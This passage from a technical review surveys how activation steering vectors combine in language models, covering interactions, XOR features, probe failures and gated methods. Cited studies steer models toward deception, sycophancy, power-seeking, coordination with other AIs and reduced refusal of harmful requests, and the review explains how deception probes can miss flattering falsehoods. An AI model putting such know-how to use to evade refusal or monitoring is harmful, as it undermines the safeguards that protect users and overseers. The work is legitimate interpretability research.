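Rescaling the sum keeps the combined push from being too strong, but each concept then gets a weaker push than it would from its own vector. If the vectors have unequal lengths, the longer one also dominates the sum. For example, if one vector is three times as long as the other and they are perpendicular, the sum has a cosine of 0.95 with the longer vector and 0.32 with the shorter one. *ORBIT* found that the lengths of its trait vectors varied a lot and that different traits had the longest vector at different layers.

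An overdose can look like an interaction between two concepts. Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B towards sycophancy on arithmetic questions, and a language model scored the coherence of the replies from 1 to 10. Coherence was 8.17 without steering, 9.21 at a strength of 0.5, and 4.17 at a strength of 1. Now imagine two identical copies of this vector, each with a strength of 0.5. Either copy alone gives 9.21 and both together give 4.17, so the interaction contrast is

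4.17 − 9.21 − 9.21 + 8.17 = −6.08

This contrast is large even though only one concept is involved. The separate effects don't predict the joint effect because coherence doesn't fall in proportion to steering strength. To identify a true interaction between two concepts, a researcher also needs to measure the effect of a single vector as long as the sum. If that vector reduces coherence by the same amount, the loss is probably due to steering strength rather than an interaction.

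### Merged and separate vectors on newer models

*SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) also compared merged and separate vectors, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It steered four traits together (seeking power, seeking wealth, accepting harmful changes to its goals, and coordinating with other AI systems), then another three (evil, hallucination and sycophancy). For each trait, it measured how steeply a judge's score rose with steering strength. The table counts the traits that responded more to vectors at separate layers than to an averaged vector.

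| Model | Difference-of-means vectors | Vectors trained by optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

Adding the vectors at separate layers mostly helped in Llama. With the difference-of-means vectors, the slope for power-seeking rose from 0.026 to 0.216 and the slope for sycophancy from 0.034 to 0.222. In Mistral, the results depended on the type of vector. With the trained vectors, using separate layers changed the slope for hallucination from 0.515 to −0.462, so steering towards hallucination reduced it.

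Wicaksana and colleagues attribute the weakness of the averaged vectors to destructive interference. Dilution could explain much of it, because averaging four vectors cuts each one to a quarter of its strength, and the researchers tested both methods over the same range of strengths. The comparison also doesn't show how each trait responds to its own vector alone, so it is unclear how much of the effect is lost when the traits are steered together.

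Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, did measure that loss. They steered writing styles such as sarcasm, formal tone and rhyme, which are easier to judge than safety behaviours and can be combined in many ways. The table shows the results of applying two vectors at once. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the change in style is relative to steering one style alone.

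| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, change in style | Qwen2.5-7B, coherence | Llama-3.1-8B, change in style | Llama-3.1-8B, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made perpendicular, then summed | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average at tuned strengths | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

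Every method of combining the vectors weakened the styles, and applying them at different layers produced some of the least coherent text. This is probably partly because the combined steering was too strong. The researchers had tuned each vector for the strongest style that kept average coherence at 75 or above, which often left little room to add a second vector.

When the two vectors were averaged at their tuned strengths, Qwen's coherence was only 47.9. This is harder to explain by vector length, because an average of two vectors can't be longer than the longer one. The low coherence could come from a true interaction between the vectors or from the tuning, which used five questions per setting. Some vectors may have produced incoherent text on other questions even when used alone.

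Adding more vectors weakened the styles further. With four vectors, most methods produced the requested styles weakly or not at all on email and summary tasks. When unit vectors were averaged, the steered text became more coherent as the number of vectors grew. This is expected, because the average of n perpendicular unit vectors has length 1/√n. With four such vectors, the average is half as long as a single vector, and each style gets only a quarter of its original push. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a developer would need to retune the strength whenever the number of vectors changes.

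### Language, refusal and conciseness

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, argue that adding steering vectors looks unreliable because earlier studies chose layers and strengths poorly. They steered three attributes: the language of the reply, less refusal of harmful requests, and conciseness. They used Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (14 and 32 billion).

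Each vector was the difference between two mean activations at the last token of the prompt, scaled to length 1. The researchers contrasted English text with text in nine other languages for the language vector, harmful with harmless requests for refusal, and the same prompts with and without an instruction to be brief for conciseness. They tested each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. Language steering worked best at the earliest of these layers and almost never worked at the latest. Refusal and conciseness steering generally worked best at the second of the four.

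They then combined the vectors, each at its own best layer and strength, and generated replies to 70 prompts per condition. Automatic classifiers identified each reply's language and whether it was unsafe, and a language model judged whether it was relevant and coherent. The conciseness score was the reduction in length relative to a baseline reply. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these measures, which is low if any one of them is low. The researchers compared this score with the one they got by prompting the model instead.

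| Combination | Compared with prompting | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language and reduced refusal | Higher on average in all four models | Widest in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Language and conciseness | Generally lower | Larger than for language and reduced refusal |
| All three | Higher in all four models | Larger than for either pair |

Prompting is a weak baseline when one goal is to reduce refusal, since developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests however the user phrases them. If prompting scored 0.9 for language, 0.9 for relevance and 0.1 for reduced refusal, its harmonic mean would be only 0.25. The researchers mention that prompted models often refused in the three-way test. This may be why the three vectors beat prompting but the language and conciseness vectors did not. Language and conciseness are easier to prompt for, because models already follow requests for a short answer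 in German well.

A high overall score also doesn't guarantee that individual replies combine the attributes, because the researchers averaged each measure over all the replies before taking the harmonic mean. If half the replies were in the target language and the other half were concise, both averages could be fairly high even if no reply was both.

The steering in the three-way test may also have been too strong overall. Reduced refusal and conciseness had the same best layer in every model, so Kang and colleagues added both vectors there. The two vectors are nearly perpendicular, and at the strengths used, their sum was 6% to 41% longer than the strongest single vector tested. The language vector had already been added to the residual stream. The greater variation with three vectors could therefore come from the total steering strength. The researchers didn't test reduced refusal and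 conciseness as a pair, which would have helped to separate the explanations.

### Do perpendicular vectors combine better?

Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors combine well when they are nearly perpendicular, and that this may even be necessary. The language and refusal vectors had a cosine similarity close to zero and combined well. The language and conciseness vectors had a slightly positive cosine similarity in late layers and combined less consistently.

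The study tested only two pairs drawn from three attributes, which is very little evidence. All the cosines were close to zero, so the study can't show what happens when vectors overlap strongly, as those for warmth and empathy do. The pairs also differed in ways other than overlap. The conciseness score counts tokens, and some languages need more tokens than English for the same content. Against an English baseline, a reply in another language with half the content but 1.5 times as many tokens per word would score 0.25 instead of 0.5, even if the vectors didn't interfere. In the study, the cosine was higher for languages that need more tokens, so the overlap and the lower scores could have the same cause.

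Kang and colleagues also compared languages within a pair. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the refusal vector lowered the score relative to language steering alone only for German and Russian, whose vectors overlapped most with the refusal vector in late layers. If two of the nine languages got worse at random, there would be a 1 in 36 chance that they were the two with the highest overlap. But the study had eight combinations of model and pair in which such a match could appear, which makes a chance match more likely. The scores before and after adding the refusal vector also came from different prompts and measures, and both vectors had entered the model before the late layers. Kang and colleagues call the result preliminary support.

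Other studies give the conjecture partial support. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) found that overlap between concepts' representations predicts errors when a model has to combine them, though it didn't test steering. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found that, in a speech model, even steering toward a single emotion tended to miss the target when that emotion's vector lay close to another's. The anger and surprise vectors had a cosine of 0.60, almost as high as the 0.65 between two anger vectors built from different speakers. About a third of the similarity between emotions disappeared when the researchers built the vectors from different speakers, so a cosine also depends on what else the training examples share.

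The writing-style results suggest that making vectors perpendicular is not enough for them to combine well. Subbiah and colleagues removed the overlap between vectors that shared a layer, but the styles still weakened by 16 to 29 points. Perpendicular vectors don't directly reinforce or cancel each other, but their sum can still be too large, and later layers can still respond to it in unexpected ways. A high cosine is therefore a useful warning, but a low one is weak evidence that a combination will work, since even random directions have low cosine similarity.

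### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Choosing the best layer for each vector also means deciding whether the layer should be best for reading a behaviour or for steering it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bajwa and Poesio chose one layer for reading each behaviour and a block of five neighbouring layers for steering it. The behaviours were deception, sycophancy and high-stakes awareness (whether the model treats a situation as having serious consequences).

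| Behaviour | Best layer for reading | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes awareness | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For two of the three behaviours, the best steering layers come about ten layers before the best layer for probing. Steering at layers 6 to 10 therefore changes the activations that a probe reads at layer 19 or 20, so a developer who does both may need to recalibrate the probe's threshold. High-stakes awareness and sycophancy also have the same best block of layers for steering, so a developer can't steer them at separate layers without moving one away from its best setting.

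Bajwa and Poesio selected the steering layers by their effect on the model's judgement. The model read a transcript and answered whether the assistant in it had, for example, been deceptive. The researchers steered only the tokens of the transcript and recorded D, the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The shift in judgement was

(D_steered − D_without) / (D_with − D_without)

where D_with and D_without are the averages for unsteered transcripts with and without the behaviour. A value of 1 means that steering made transcripts without the behaviour look like those with it.

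They tested behaviour separately by having the steered model write its own replies. A language model gave each of 24 replies per setting two scores from 1 to 10, one for the behaviour and one for coherence. The table shows results for difference-of-means vectors on data unlike the training data.

| Test | Strength | Shift in judgement | Behaviour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, real conversations | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 6.21 |
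| High stakes, real conversations | 2 | 1.34 | 2.38 | 3.92 |
| Deception, role-play | 0 | 0 | 6.71 | 6.25 |
| Deception, role-play | 2 | 0.35 | 6.71 | 4.12 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 1.04 | 8.17 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.12 | 9.21 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 1 | −0.92 | 9.42 | 4.17 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The high-stakes vector completely changed how the model judged other conversations but barely changed its own replies. At a strength of 1, the sycophancy vector made the model give in to the user almost every time, but moved its judgement towards calling transcripts of this behaviour honest. The layers that work best for changing a model's judgement may therefore be the wrong ones for changing what it writes.

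At a strength of 2, the sycophancy score fell back to 1.00 because the text had become too incoherent to express agreement. A low score for an unwanted behaviour can therefore mean that steering has broken the model, so tests of combined vectors also need to measure coherence.

The strengths are also larger than they look, because at a strength of 1 the researchers added the whole gap between the class averages at each of the block's five layers. If the five vectors point in similar directions, their effects build up in the residual stream and can push the activation well beyond its normal range.

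Bajwa and Poesio also show two replies from their interface for steering two behaviours at once. In the first example, they steered towards deception at a strength of 1 and sycophancy at 0.75. When a user planned to swim the English Channel without a life vest, the model endorsed the plan while making halting, suspicious corrections, so both behaviours were arguably present. In the second, they steered towards deception at 1.75 and high-stakes awareness at 1.5. When a user wanted to eat some good food, the reply began by saying that the sky was falling.

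At a strength of 2, the deception and high-stakes awareness vectors each reduced coherence on their own, so the second reply may have failed because the steering was too strong. It doesn't show that the two concepts interfere with each other. Bajwa and Poesio don't give a reply to the same prompt with only one of the vectors applied. They call the feature exploratory and leave a systematic evaluation of combined behaviours to future work.

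## Why does adding and subtracting concepts fail for some combinations?

Adding two steering vectors assumes that each concept shifts the activation in the same way whatever else the text expresses. If flattery changes how a model represents a falsehood, the separate vectors for flattery and falsehood won't add up to the shift that the two produce together, whatever strengths a developer chooses. The assumption comes from earlier research on word vectors.

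### King − man + woman

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained a language model that gave each word a vector. They found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a result very close to the vector for "queen". Their method assumes that all pairs of words with the same relation differ by the same offset. *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (2015) explains that "king" means roughly "royal male human", so the arithmetic replaces "male" with "female" and keeps "royal" and "human".

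These words form a four-cell design, in which "woman" is neither royal nor male, "queen" is only royal, "man" is only male, and "king" is both. The arithmetic gives exactly "queen" if

king − queen − man + woman = 0

which is the interaction contrast applied to whole vectors.

The general evidence for constant offsets was weaker than this example suggests. The best vectors of Mikolov and colleagues correctly answered 39.6% of 8,000 grammatical questions, such as completing "see, saw, return" with "returned". Guessing would almost never be right. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) found that the result of the arithmetic was closest to the word it started from 93% of the time. Researchers therefore exclude the input words from the possible answers. With that rule, accuracy ranged from 13% to 90% depending on the relation. For plurals, choosing the nearest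 neighbour of the singular was right 70% of the time without any arithmetic, so a correct answer may only show that "banana" and "bananas" have similar vectors.

Some concepts can't have a constant offset. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday points 154 degrees away from the step from Thursday to Friday, so adding the same vector to each day can't always produce the next day.

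### A probe that never sees the interaction

The two-concept model used so far needs one more term to describe concepts that change each other:

h = a·u + b·v + ab·w

Here a is 1 if concept A is present and 0 if it isn't, and b is defined the same way for concept B. The vector w, which earlier stood for a probe's direction, is now the interaction, and it is added only when both concepts are present. Adding A therefore shifts the activation by u when B is absent and by u + w when B is present.

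If B is absent from all the training data, ab is always zero and the data contain no information about w. A difference of means then gives u, and more examples of the same kind or a better training method wouldn't reveal the interaction. Checking for confounding wouldn't help either, because a concept that never varies can't be correlated with the label.

Suppose A is known falsehood, B is flattery, and the vectors are u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and w = (−0.8, 0.6). The table compares a probe trained only on plain replies with one trained on equal numbers of all four kinds of reply. Each probe uses the difference between the two class means as its direction and sets its threshold halfway between them.

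| Reply | Activation | Plain-data probe (threshold 0.5) | Balanced probe (threshold 0.375) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Falsehood only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Flattery only | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Both | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The plain-data probe classifies plain replies and honest flattery correctly but misses every flattering falsehood. The balanced probe points along u + w/2 = (0.6, 0.3) and classifies all four kinds of reply correctly.

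Subtracting the flattery vector before applying the plain-data probe doesn't help, because it turns (0.2, 1.6) into (0.2, 0.6), which still scores 0.2. Steering has the same problem, since adding u + v to a plain, honest reply gives (1, 1) instead of (0.2, 1.6).

An interaction w doesn't always cause errors. The plain-data probe separates true from false flattering replies by ‖u‖² + u·w, so a w perpendicular to u leaves that gap unchanged. The damage depends on how large w is and whether it points against u. Checking every pair takes a lot of work, because ten concepts have 45 pairs and each pair could have its own w.

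### Deception is already a combination

A lie is a false statement made by someone who knows it is false and intends to mislead. Someone who makes an honest mistake has neither that knowledge nor that intention, while an actor reciting a false line knows it is false but doesn't intend to mislead.

Even without interactions, detecting such a combination is harder than detecting its parts. If each ingredient adds 1 to a probe's score, a lie, which has three ingredients, scores 3 and a recited falsehood, which has two, scores 2, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. But ingredients vary in strength. If the statement is blatantly false and the model is certain of that, those two ingredients might add 1.3 each, and the recited line would score 2.6 and be wrongly flagged as a lie.

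A model may also have a direction that becomes active only when all three ingredients are present. To isolate it, a researcher needs training examples with only some of the ingredients. Data that contrasts lies with ordinary honest statements changes all three at once, so the resulting vector mixes the ingredients with any interactions between them. Subtracting an "intention" vector from that vector might not leave a harmless falsehood. Sycophantic agreement raises the same problem because it combines agreement with falsehood.

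### Do models represent the XOR of unrelated features?

The exclusive or of two features, written a XOR b, is true when exactly one of them is present. If the representations of a and b add, no linear probe can read their XOR perfectly. When all four combinations are equally common, a probe's accuracy is at most 75%, which it can reach by detecting whether at least one feature is present.

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) concluded that language models often make XORs of arbitrary features linearly readable, a suggestion by Rohin Shah that Marks had set out to disprove. Marks tested LLaMA-2-13B on true and false statements, such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States." Each statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:" and was written with or without "not". Linear probes read the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" with perfect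 or nearly perfect accuracy, although the combination has no obvious use. Other pairs of arbitrary features gave similar results.

An XOR direction matters for safety probes because it is a kind of interaction. Suppose A and B add u and v to the activation, and their XOR adds x. Since a XOR b = a + b − 2ab,

h = a(u + x) + b(v + x) − 2ab·x

which is the earlier model with an interaction of −2x. If B is absent during training, A and "A XOR B" have identical labels, so a difference of means gives u + x. When B is present, the XOR part works against the probe.

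The table shows the scores if the three directions are perpendicular and u has length 1.

| Concepts present | x as long as u (threshold 1) | x half as long (threshold 0.625) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 2 | 1.25 |
| B only | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the lengths are equal, the probe classifies perfectly when B is absent but is useless when B is present. If x is half as long, the probe still classifies all four cases correctly, though with a smaller margin when B is present.

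Marks's results seem closer to the second case. The feature "contains not" lined up with the strongest direction of variation in the activations and "begins with Alice" with the third strongest, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" transferred much less well to negated ones, as in the earlier studies of negation.

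### Where the XORs come from

In replies to the post, Shah argued that basic features should be stronger than XORs because they are more useful to the model, and that many XORs may arise by accident. Another commenter suggested that a model computes A slightly differently when B is present, for instance because both rely on the same attention heads. Even a small systematic difference would let a probe detect the XOR.

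*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that even a random nonlinear network makes almost any smooth target linearly readable if it has enough features. But chance alone doesn't seem to explain the results in LLaMA. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes no longer beat 75% on the XOR of "Alice" and "not". In a commenter's small random networks, the XOR became readable only when the input stored each feature many times.

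*Compressed Computation* (2025) offers an explanation based on a small network trained to compute whether two features are both present. A probe can also read the XOR of the two features from the neurons that do this, but it needs weights as large as 13.3, compared with 4 for a single feature. Most probe training penalises large weights, so a probe would tend to favour the single feature. This could explain why probes often generalise even though they could read the XOR.

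The result may not hold for all models and features. One commenter tested the combination of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews in another model. Probes classified each feature with over 90% accuracy but the XOR of the two with at most 75%, which is possible without an XOR direction. The commenter called this result preliminary and had low confidence in it.

The number of dimensions also limits how many combinations of features a model can represent. A proof in the replies implies that making every XOR of n features linearly readable, including XORs of three or more, takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120, too few for 25 features.

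### How common are interactions?

Reading an XOR shows that an interaction exists but not how large it is. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured its size for words that can belong to more than one grammatical class, such as "walk" as a noun or a verb. They split the average activation for word i in class c into

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

where μ is the overall average, α belongs to the word, β belongs to the class, and γ is whatever the first three don't predict. This γ plays the role of w. To keep noise from looking like an interaction, they estimated each part on two halves of the data and measured how well the halves agreed.

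All six pretrained language models tested showed an interaction, and it grew in later layers. The word and class parts were nearly perpendicular, but the interaction overlapped with both, so it could distort a probe for either.

Interactions can appear even when the task doesn't require them. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class effects simply added. Networks with ReLU units still developed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs at the widest layer, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The interaction was small, with a median of 0.6% of the measured representation. A linear network can't create an interaction from inputs that only add.

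Most combinations may still be close to additive. *PolySAE* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder that can also learn products of features. Of roughly 50 million pairs of its most active features, 292,361 (about 0.6%) had a non-negligible interaction. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) reports that word, sentence and graph vectors are largely additive, with consistent exceptions. These results don't show whether safety concepts are among the exceptions, so a developer can't assume they are typical.

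### Red squares and blue triangles

Colours and shapes are a good test of concept arithmetic because researchers can combine them freely. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) built vectors for all 36 pairs of six colours and six shapes in three models that process both images and text. They used these vectors to make a model respond, for example, as if a red square were a blue triangle.

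For a source pair A and a target pair B, with vectors of length 1, the intervention at each image token is

h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B

Steering from a source concept A to a target concept B removes whatever the activation contains along A's vector and adds the same amount along B's. Steering counted as successful only if the model reported B, stopped reporting A, and still reported a third, unrelated object.

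| How the researchers built each pair's vector | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that learns which tokens to weight | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| The same probe, restricted to ten dimensions | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 53.5% | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| Average activation for the pair, minus the overall average | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

The probes in the first row detected their pairs with 98% to 99.9% accuracy on new images, so poor detection doesn't explain why they failed at steering. In Qwen, the probe on averaged tokens was less accurate at detection (88%) but steered much better. Part of the gap between probes and averages may come from the training images, since the probes were trained on crowded scenes and the averages came from images of a single object.

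Based on the success of the averages, Savietto and colleagues suggest that the models bind colour and shape additively. However, they never steered with the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Each average came from images of the complete pair, so the vector for "red square" includes any interaction between red and square. The 78.1% and 75.3% show that a pair has a usable direction, but not whether that direction is the sum of its parts.

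The researchers also found that pairs with a shared colour or shape had more similar vectors, and that it didn't matter which colour or shape they shared. This shows that the vectors have common parts, but it doesn't rule out an interaction. Suppose each pair's vector is the sum of a colour part, a shape part and a part unique to the pair, all perpendicular and equally long. Two pairs with the same colour would then have a cosine of 1/3, whichever colour it was. Without the unique part, the cosine would be 1/2, but it would still be the same for every colour.

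A direct test would repeat the "king" and "queen" arithmetic:

red circle + blue square − blue circle

If colour and shape simply add, this sum equals the red-square vector. With the unique parts just described, its cosine with the red-square vector would be only 0.52. Steering with the sum would show whether the unique parts are enough to change what the model identifies.

The best evidence that colour has a constant effect comes from a separate experiment on photographs. Vectors for single colours, averaged from synthetic shapes, changed the reported colour of real objects 85% to 96% of the time. A similar test with shapes worked at most 26% of the time. Colour seems to transfer across objects much better than shape does, although real shapes are also harder to define.

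### Which colour belongs to which shape?

Pure addition also fails to record which features belong together. A red square beside a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a blue square beside a red circle, so an activation that was just the sum of those four features would be identical for both scenes. A model can avoid this by storing the two objects at different tokens or by using an interaction that marks which colour goes with which shape.

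Models do make errors of this kind. Savietto and colleagues asked them whether a particular colour–shape pair appeared among up to about 40 objects. Accuracy fell as the vector of the most similar other object got closer to the target's. The correlations between this similarity and accuracy ranged from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present, and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. *Adversarial Concept Search* found a similar pattern in questions that required a language model to combine two facts.

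Conversations pose the same problem when only one speaker is lying. If a probe averages activations over the whole conversation, and those activations encode only "falsehood", "user" and "assistant" as separate features, it can't distinguish a false statement by the user from one by the assistant. Reading only the assistant's tokens reduces the problem, though those tokens can still carry information about what the user said.

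### Why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another

Even a single steering vector can have different effects on different prompts. To explain this, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hypothesis that keeps a fixed direction for each concept but allows the directions to overlap.

For a given prompt, imagine a line from the current activation to one that would produce fluent text with the target concept. This line is the axis of the cylinder. A steering vector built from other prompts rarely points exactly along it, so it splits into

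v = v_axis + v_plane + remainder

The first part pushes towards the target, and the second pushes sideways, in a plane chosen to capture the target concept's sideways component and the main sideways component of the other concepts. Some sideways directions, called sensitive sectors, favour the target and make it appear at a lower steering strength, while others favour competing concepts and delay or suppress it.

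Gao and colleagues argue that a developer can estimate the size of the sideways push but can't reliably tell whether the push falls in a sensitive sector. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference between two activations. The same steering vector may therefore help with one mixture and hinder with another.

These predictions were tested on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. When the sideways part of a vector was shrunk, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. This fits the hypothesis, but shrinking one part also shortens the whole vector, which weakens the steering, and weaker steering would have both effects.

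Another test compared pairs of prompts. If the axis determined the sensitive sector, prompts with similar axes should need similar steering strengths. Gao and colleagues found no such relationship in Gemma (correlation −0.034). A correlation near zero could also mean that the required strength depended on some other property of the prompt, or that the measurements were noisy.

They also optimised vectors for individual prompts and mapped how sideways pushes changed the model's loss on a target sentence. Some directions lowered the loss and others raised it, in a pattern that stayed stable along the axis. But most smooth functions rise in one direction and fall in the opposite one, so finding both kinds of direction is weak evidence for this particular geometry.

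The experiments steered one concept at a time, so they don't test combinations. If the hypothesis is right, a second vector could move the first into or out of its sensitive sector, depending on the prompt. The effects of two vectors might then appear to add on average but fail to add on many individual prompts. A test of combined steering should therefore report both the average effect and how much it varies between prompts.

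### Building sycophancy from personality traits

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose using concept arithmetic on a safety behaviour. They start from HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Each has narrower subtraits, which they combine into several possible recipes for sycophancy:

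- flexibility + sentimentality − inquisitiveness, for agreement that keeps the peace
- social self-esteem + patience − modesty, for strategic flattery

If the recipes worked, a developer could adjust the traits behind one kind of sycophancy without changing useful forms of agreeableness. The recipes would work only if each trait had the same effect in combination as it has alone.

The paper by Jain and colleagues leaves the subtrait vectors, the sums of vectors and all steering to future work. They built vectors for sycophancy and the six broad traits from 200 pairs of examples each, in four models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and measured the cosine similarity between the sycophancy vector and each trait vector. Their later study of warm, ingratiating and conflict-avoiding sycophancy didn't test sums of trait vectors either, because it combined the traits in written personas.

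The cosines give little support to the simplest recipe, agreeableness − conscientiousness, which the paper offers as an example. If those two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their difference has a cosine of −0.71 with conscientiousness. But the measured sycophancy vector had little or no relation to conscientiousness and aligned most strongly with extraversion. It was also notably related to honesty-humility. The researchers attribute this to subtraits such as modesty amplifying sycophancy, but the recipe for strategic flattery subtracts modesty.

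These comparisons don't rule out the other recipes, because the subtraits within a broad trait may differ in ways the comparisons miss. Even a high cosine between a recipe and the sycophancy vector wouldn't show that the recipe causes sycophancy. Testing this would require steering with each trait alone, with the sum, and with the sycophancy vector at the same length, then measuring agreement with both true and false claims.

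## Do methods built for several concepts work better?

Plain addition gives every steering vector a fixed direction and usually a fixed strength, so it can't adjust when one concept changes the effect of another. Researchers have tried making the vectors perpendicular, adjusting their strengths token by token, and replacing addition with a different operation. Several of these methods beat plain addition in their developers' tests. But few of the tests combined two safety concepts, and none fully retuned plain addition for each combination, even though choosing the right layers and strengths can greatly improve it.

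### Making two vectors perpendicular

The simplest remedy removes from one vector whatever it shares with the other. Suppose v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1 and have a cosine of 0.6. Removing the shared part from v_B gives

v_B − 0.6v_A = (0, 0.8)

This remainder is 80% as long as v_B. Adding it moves the activation by 0.64 along v_B instead of 1, which is 36% less. A developer can restore the full movement by multiplying the remainder by 1/0.64, but the result, (0, 1.25), is longer than v_B. The order also matters, because removing the shared part from v_A instead would weaken A and leave B intact.

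Perpendicular vectors can still have overlapping effects, because later layers may respond to a concept along a different direction from the one used to steer it. Suppose the amount of A in the reply depends on r·h, where r = (1, 0.5). Adding v_B raises r·h by 1.0, and adding only the perpendicular remainder still raises it by 0.4. Eliminating the side effect would require a vector perpendicular to r, but r is usually unknown. This may be why removing a known refusal direction from steering vectors helped much less than removing a direction found by testing the model's refusals.

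### MAT-Steer: learning the vectors and gates together

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, encourage the vectors to be perpendicular during training. Their method, MAT-Steer, gives each concept t a vector θ_t and a gate, which sets how strongly to add the vector at each token:

a′ = a + Σ σ(w_t·a + b_t)θ_t

Here a is the output of an attention layer, and σ keeps each gate between 0 and 1. The method then rescales a′ to the length of a.

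Training adjusts the vectors and gates so that steered activations from undesirable replies resemble activations from desirable ones. One penalty, based on the squared cosines between vectors, discourages them from overlapping. Another discourages gates from opening on replies that are already desirable. A sparsity penalty keeps the gates mostly closed on undesirable replies, so that few vectors act on any one token. When the researchers removed each component in turn, removing the sparsity penalty made the largest difference.

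MAT-Steer, a steering method, pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards truthfulness and away from toxicity and bias at the same time. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 49.9% to 61.9% for truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% for toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% for bias. MAT-Steer beat fine-tuning and four other steering methods on all three.

All three are safety concepts, but each question set measures only one. The results therefore don't show what happens when a single answer could be both false and biased. The main comparison also leaves out the sum of separately built vectors, so it can't show whether MAT-Steer improves on plain addition.

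MAT-Steer did less well in later tests. In *ORBIT*'s tests on pairs of personality traits in Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised the average trait score only from 1.42 to 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 10, while plain addition reached 2.04. The two studies' results also differ on writing quality. Nguyen and colleagues found that MAT-Steer's replies usually beat those of other methods on the average of five scores, but one of the five is verbosity, which measures length, so a longer reply can win without being better. In *ORBIT*, where replies were meant to be helpful, coherent and short, MAT-Steer's were longer and less helpful than the unsteered model's.

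### Gates that respond to the other vectors

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, keep ordinary difference-of-means vectors and train only the gates. At every layer, they compute

h′ = h + Σ (w_a·h + b_a)d_a

where d_a is the fixed vector for concept a and the bracket is its gate. Unlike MAT-Steer's gates, these can be negative, so a gate can push away from its own concept when the combination calls for it.

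The researchers first train each concept's gate alone, using 60 examples. They then train the gates for each combination jointly, with all the vectors active, on replies that show every desired property. This lets each gate adjust to activations that the other vectors have already changed.

They tested nine models on 126 pairs, each combining one of nine languages with one of 14 behaviours. The behaviours were two opposite versions of each of seven properties, such as formality, truthfulness, refusal and toxicity. The score is the harmonic mean of success on each property and, for most behaviours, relevance.

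| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first fixed | 78.3 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Plain addition | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

The 33-point gap between jointly trained gates and plain addition overstates the value of gates. For plain addition, the researchers chose each vector's strength by testing it alone, then added the vectors at every layer without retuning them for the pair. The 15-point gap between separately trained gates and plain addition is a fairer measure, because neither method was adjusted to the combination.

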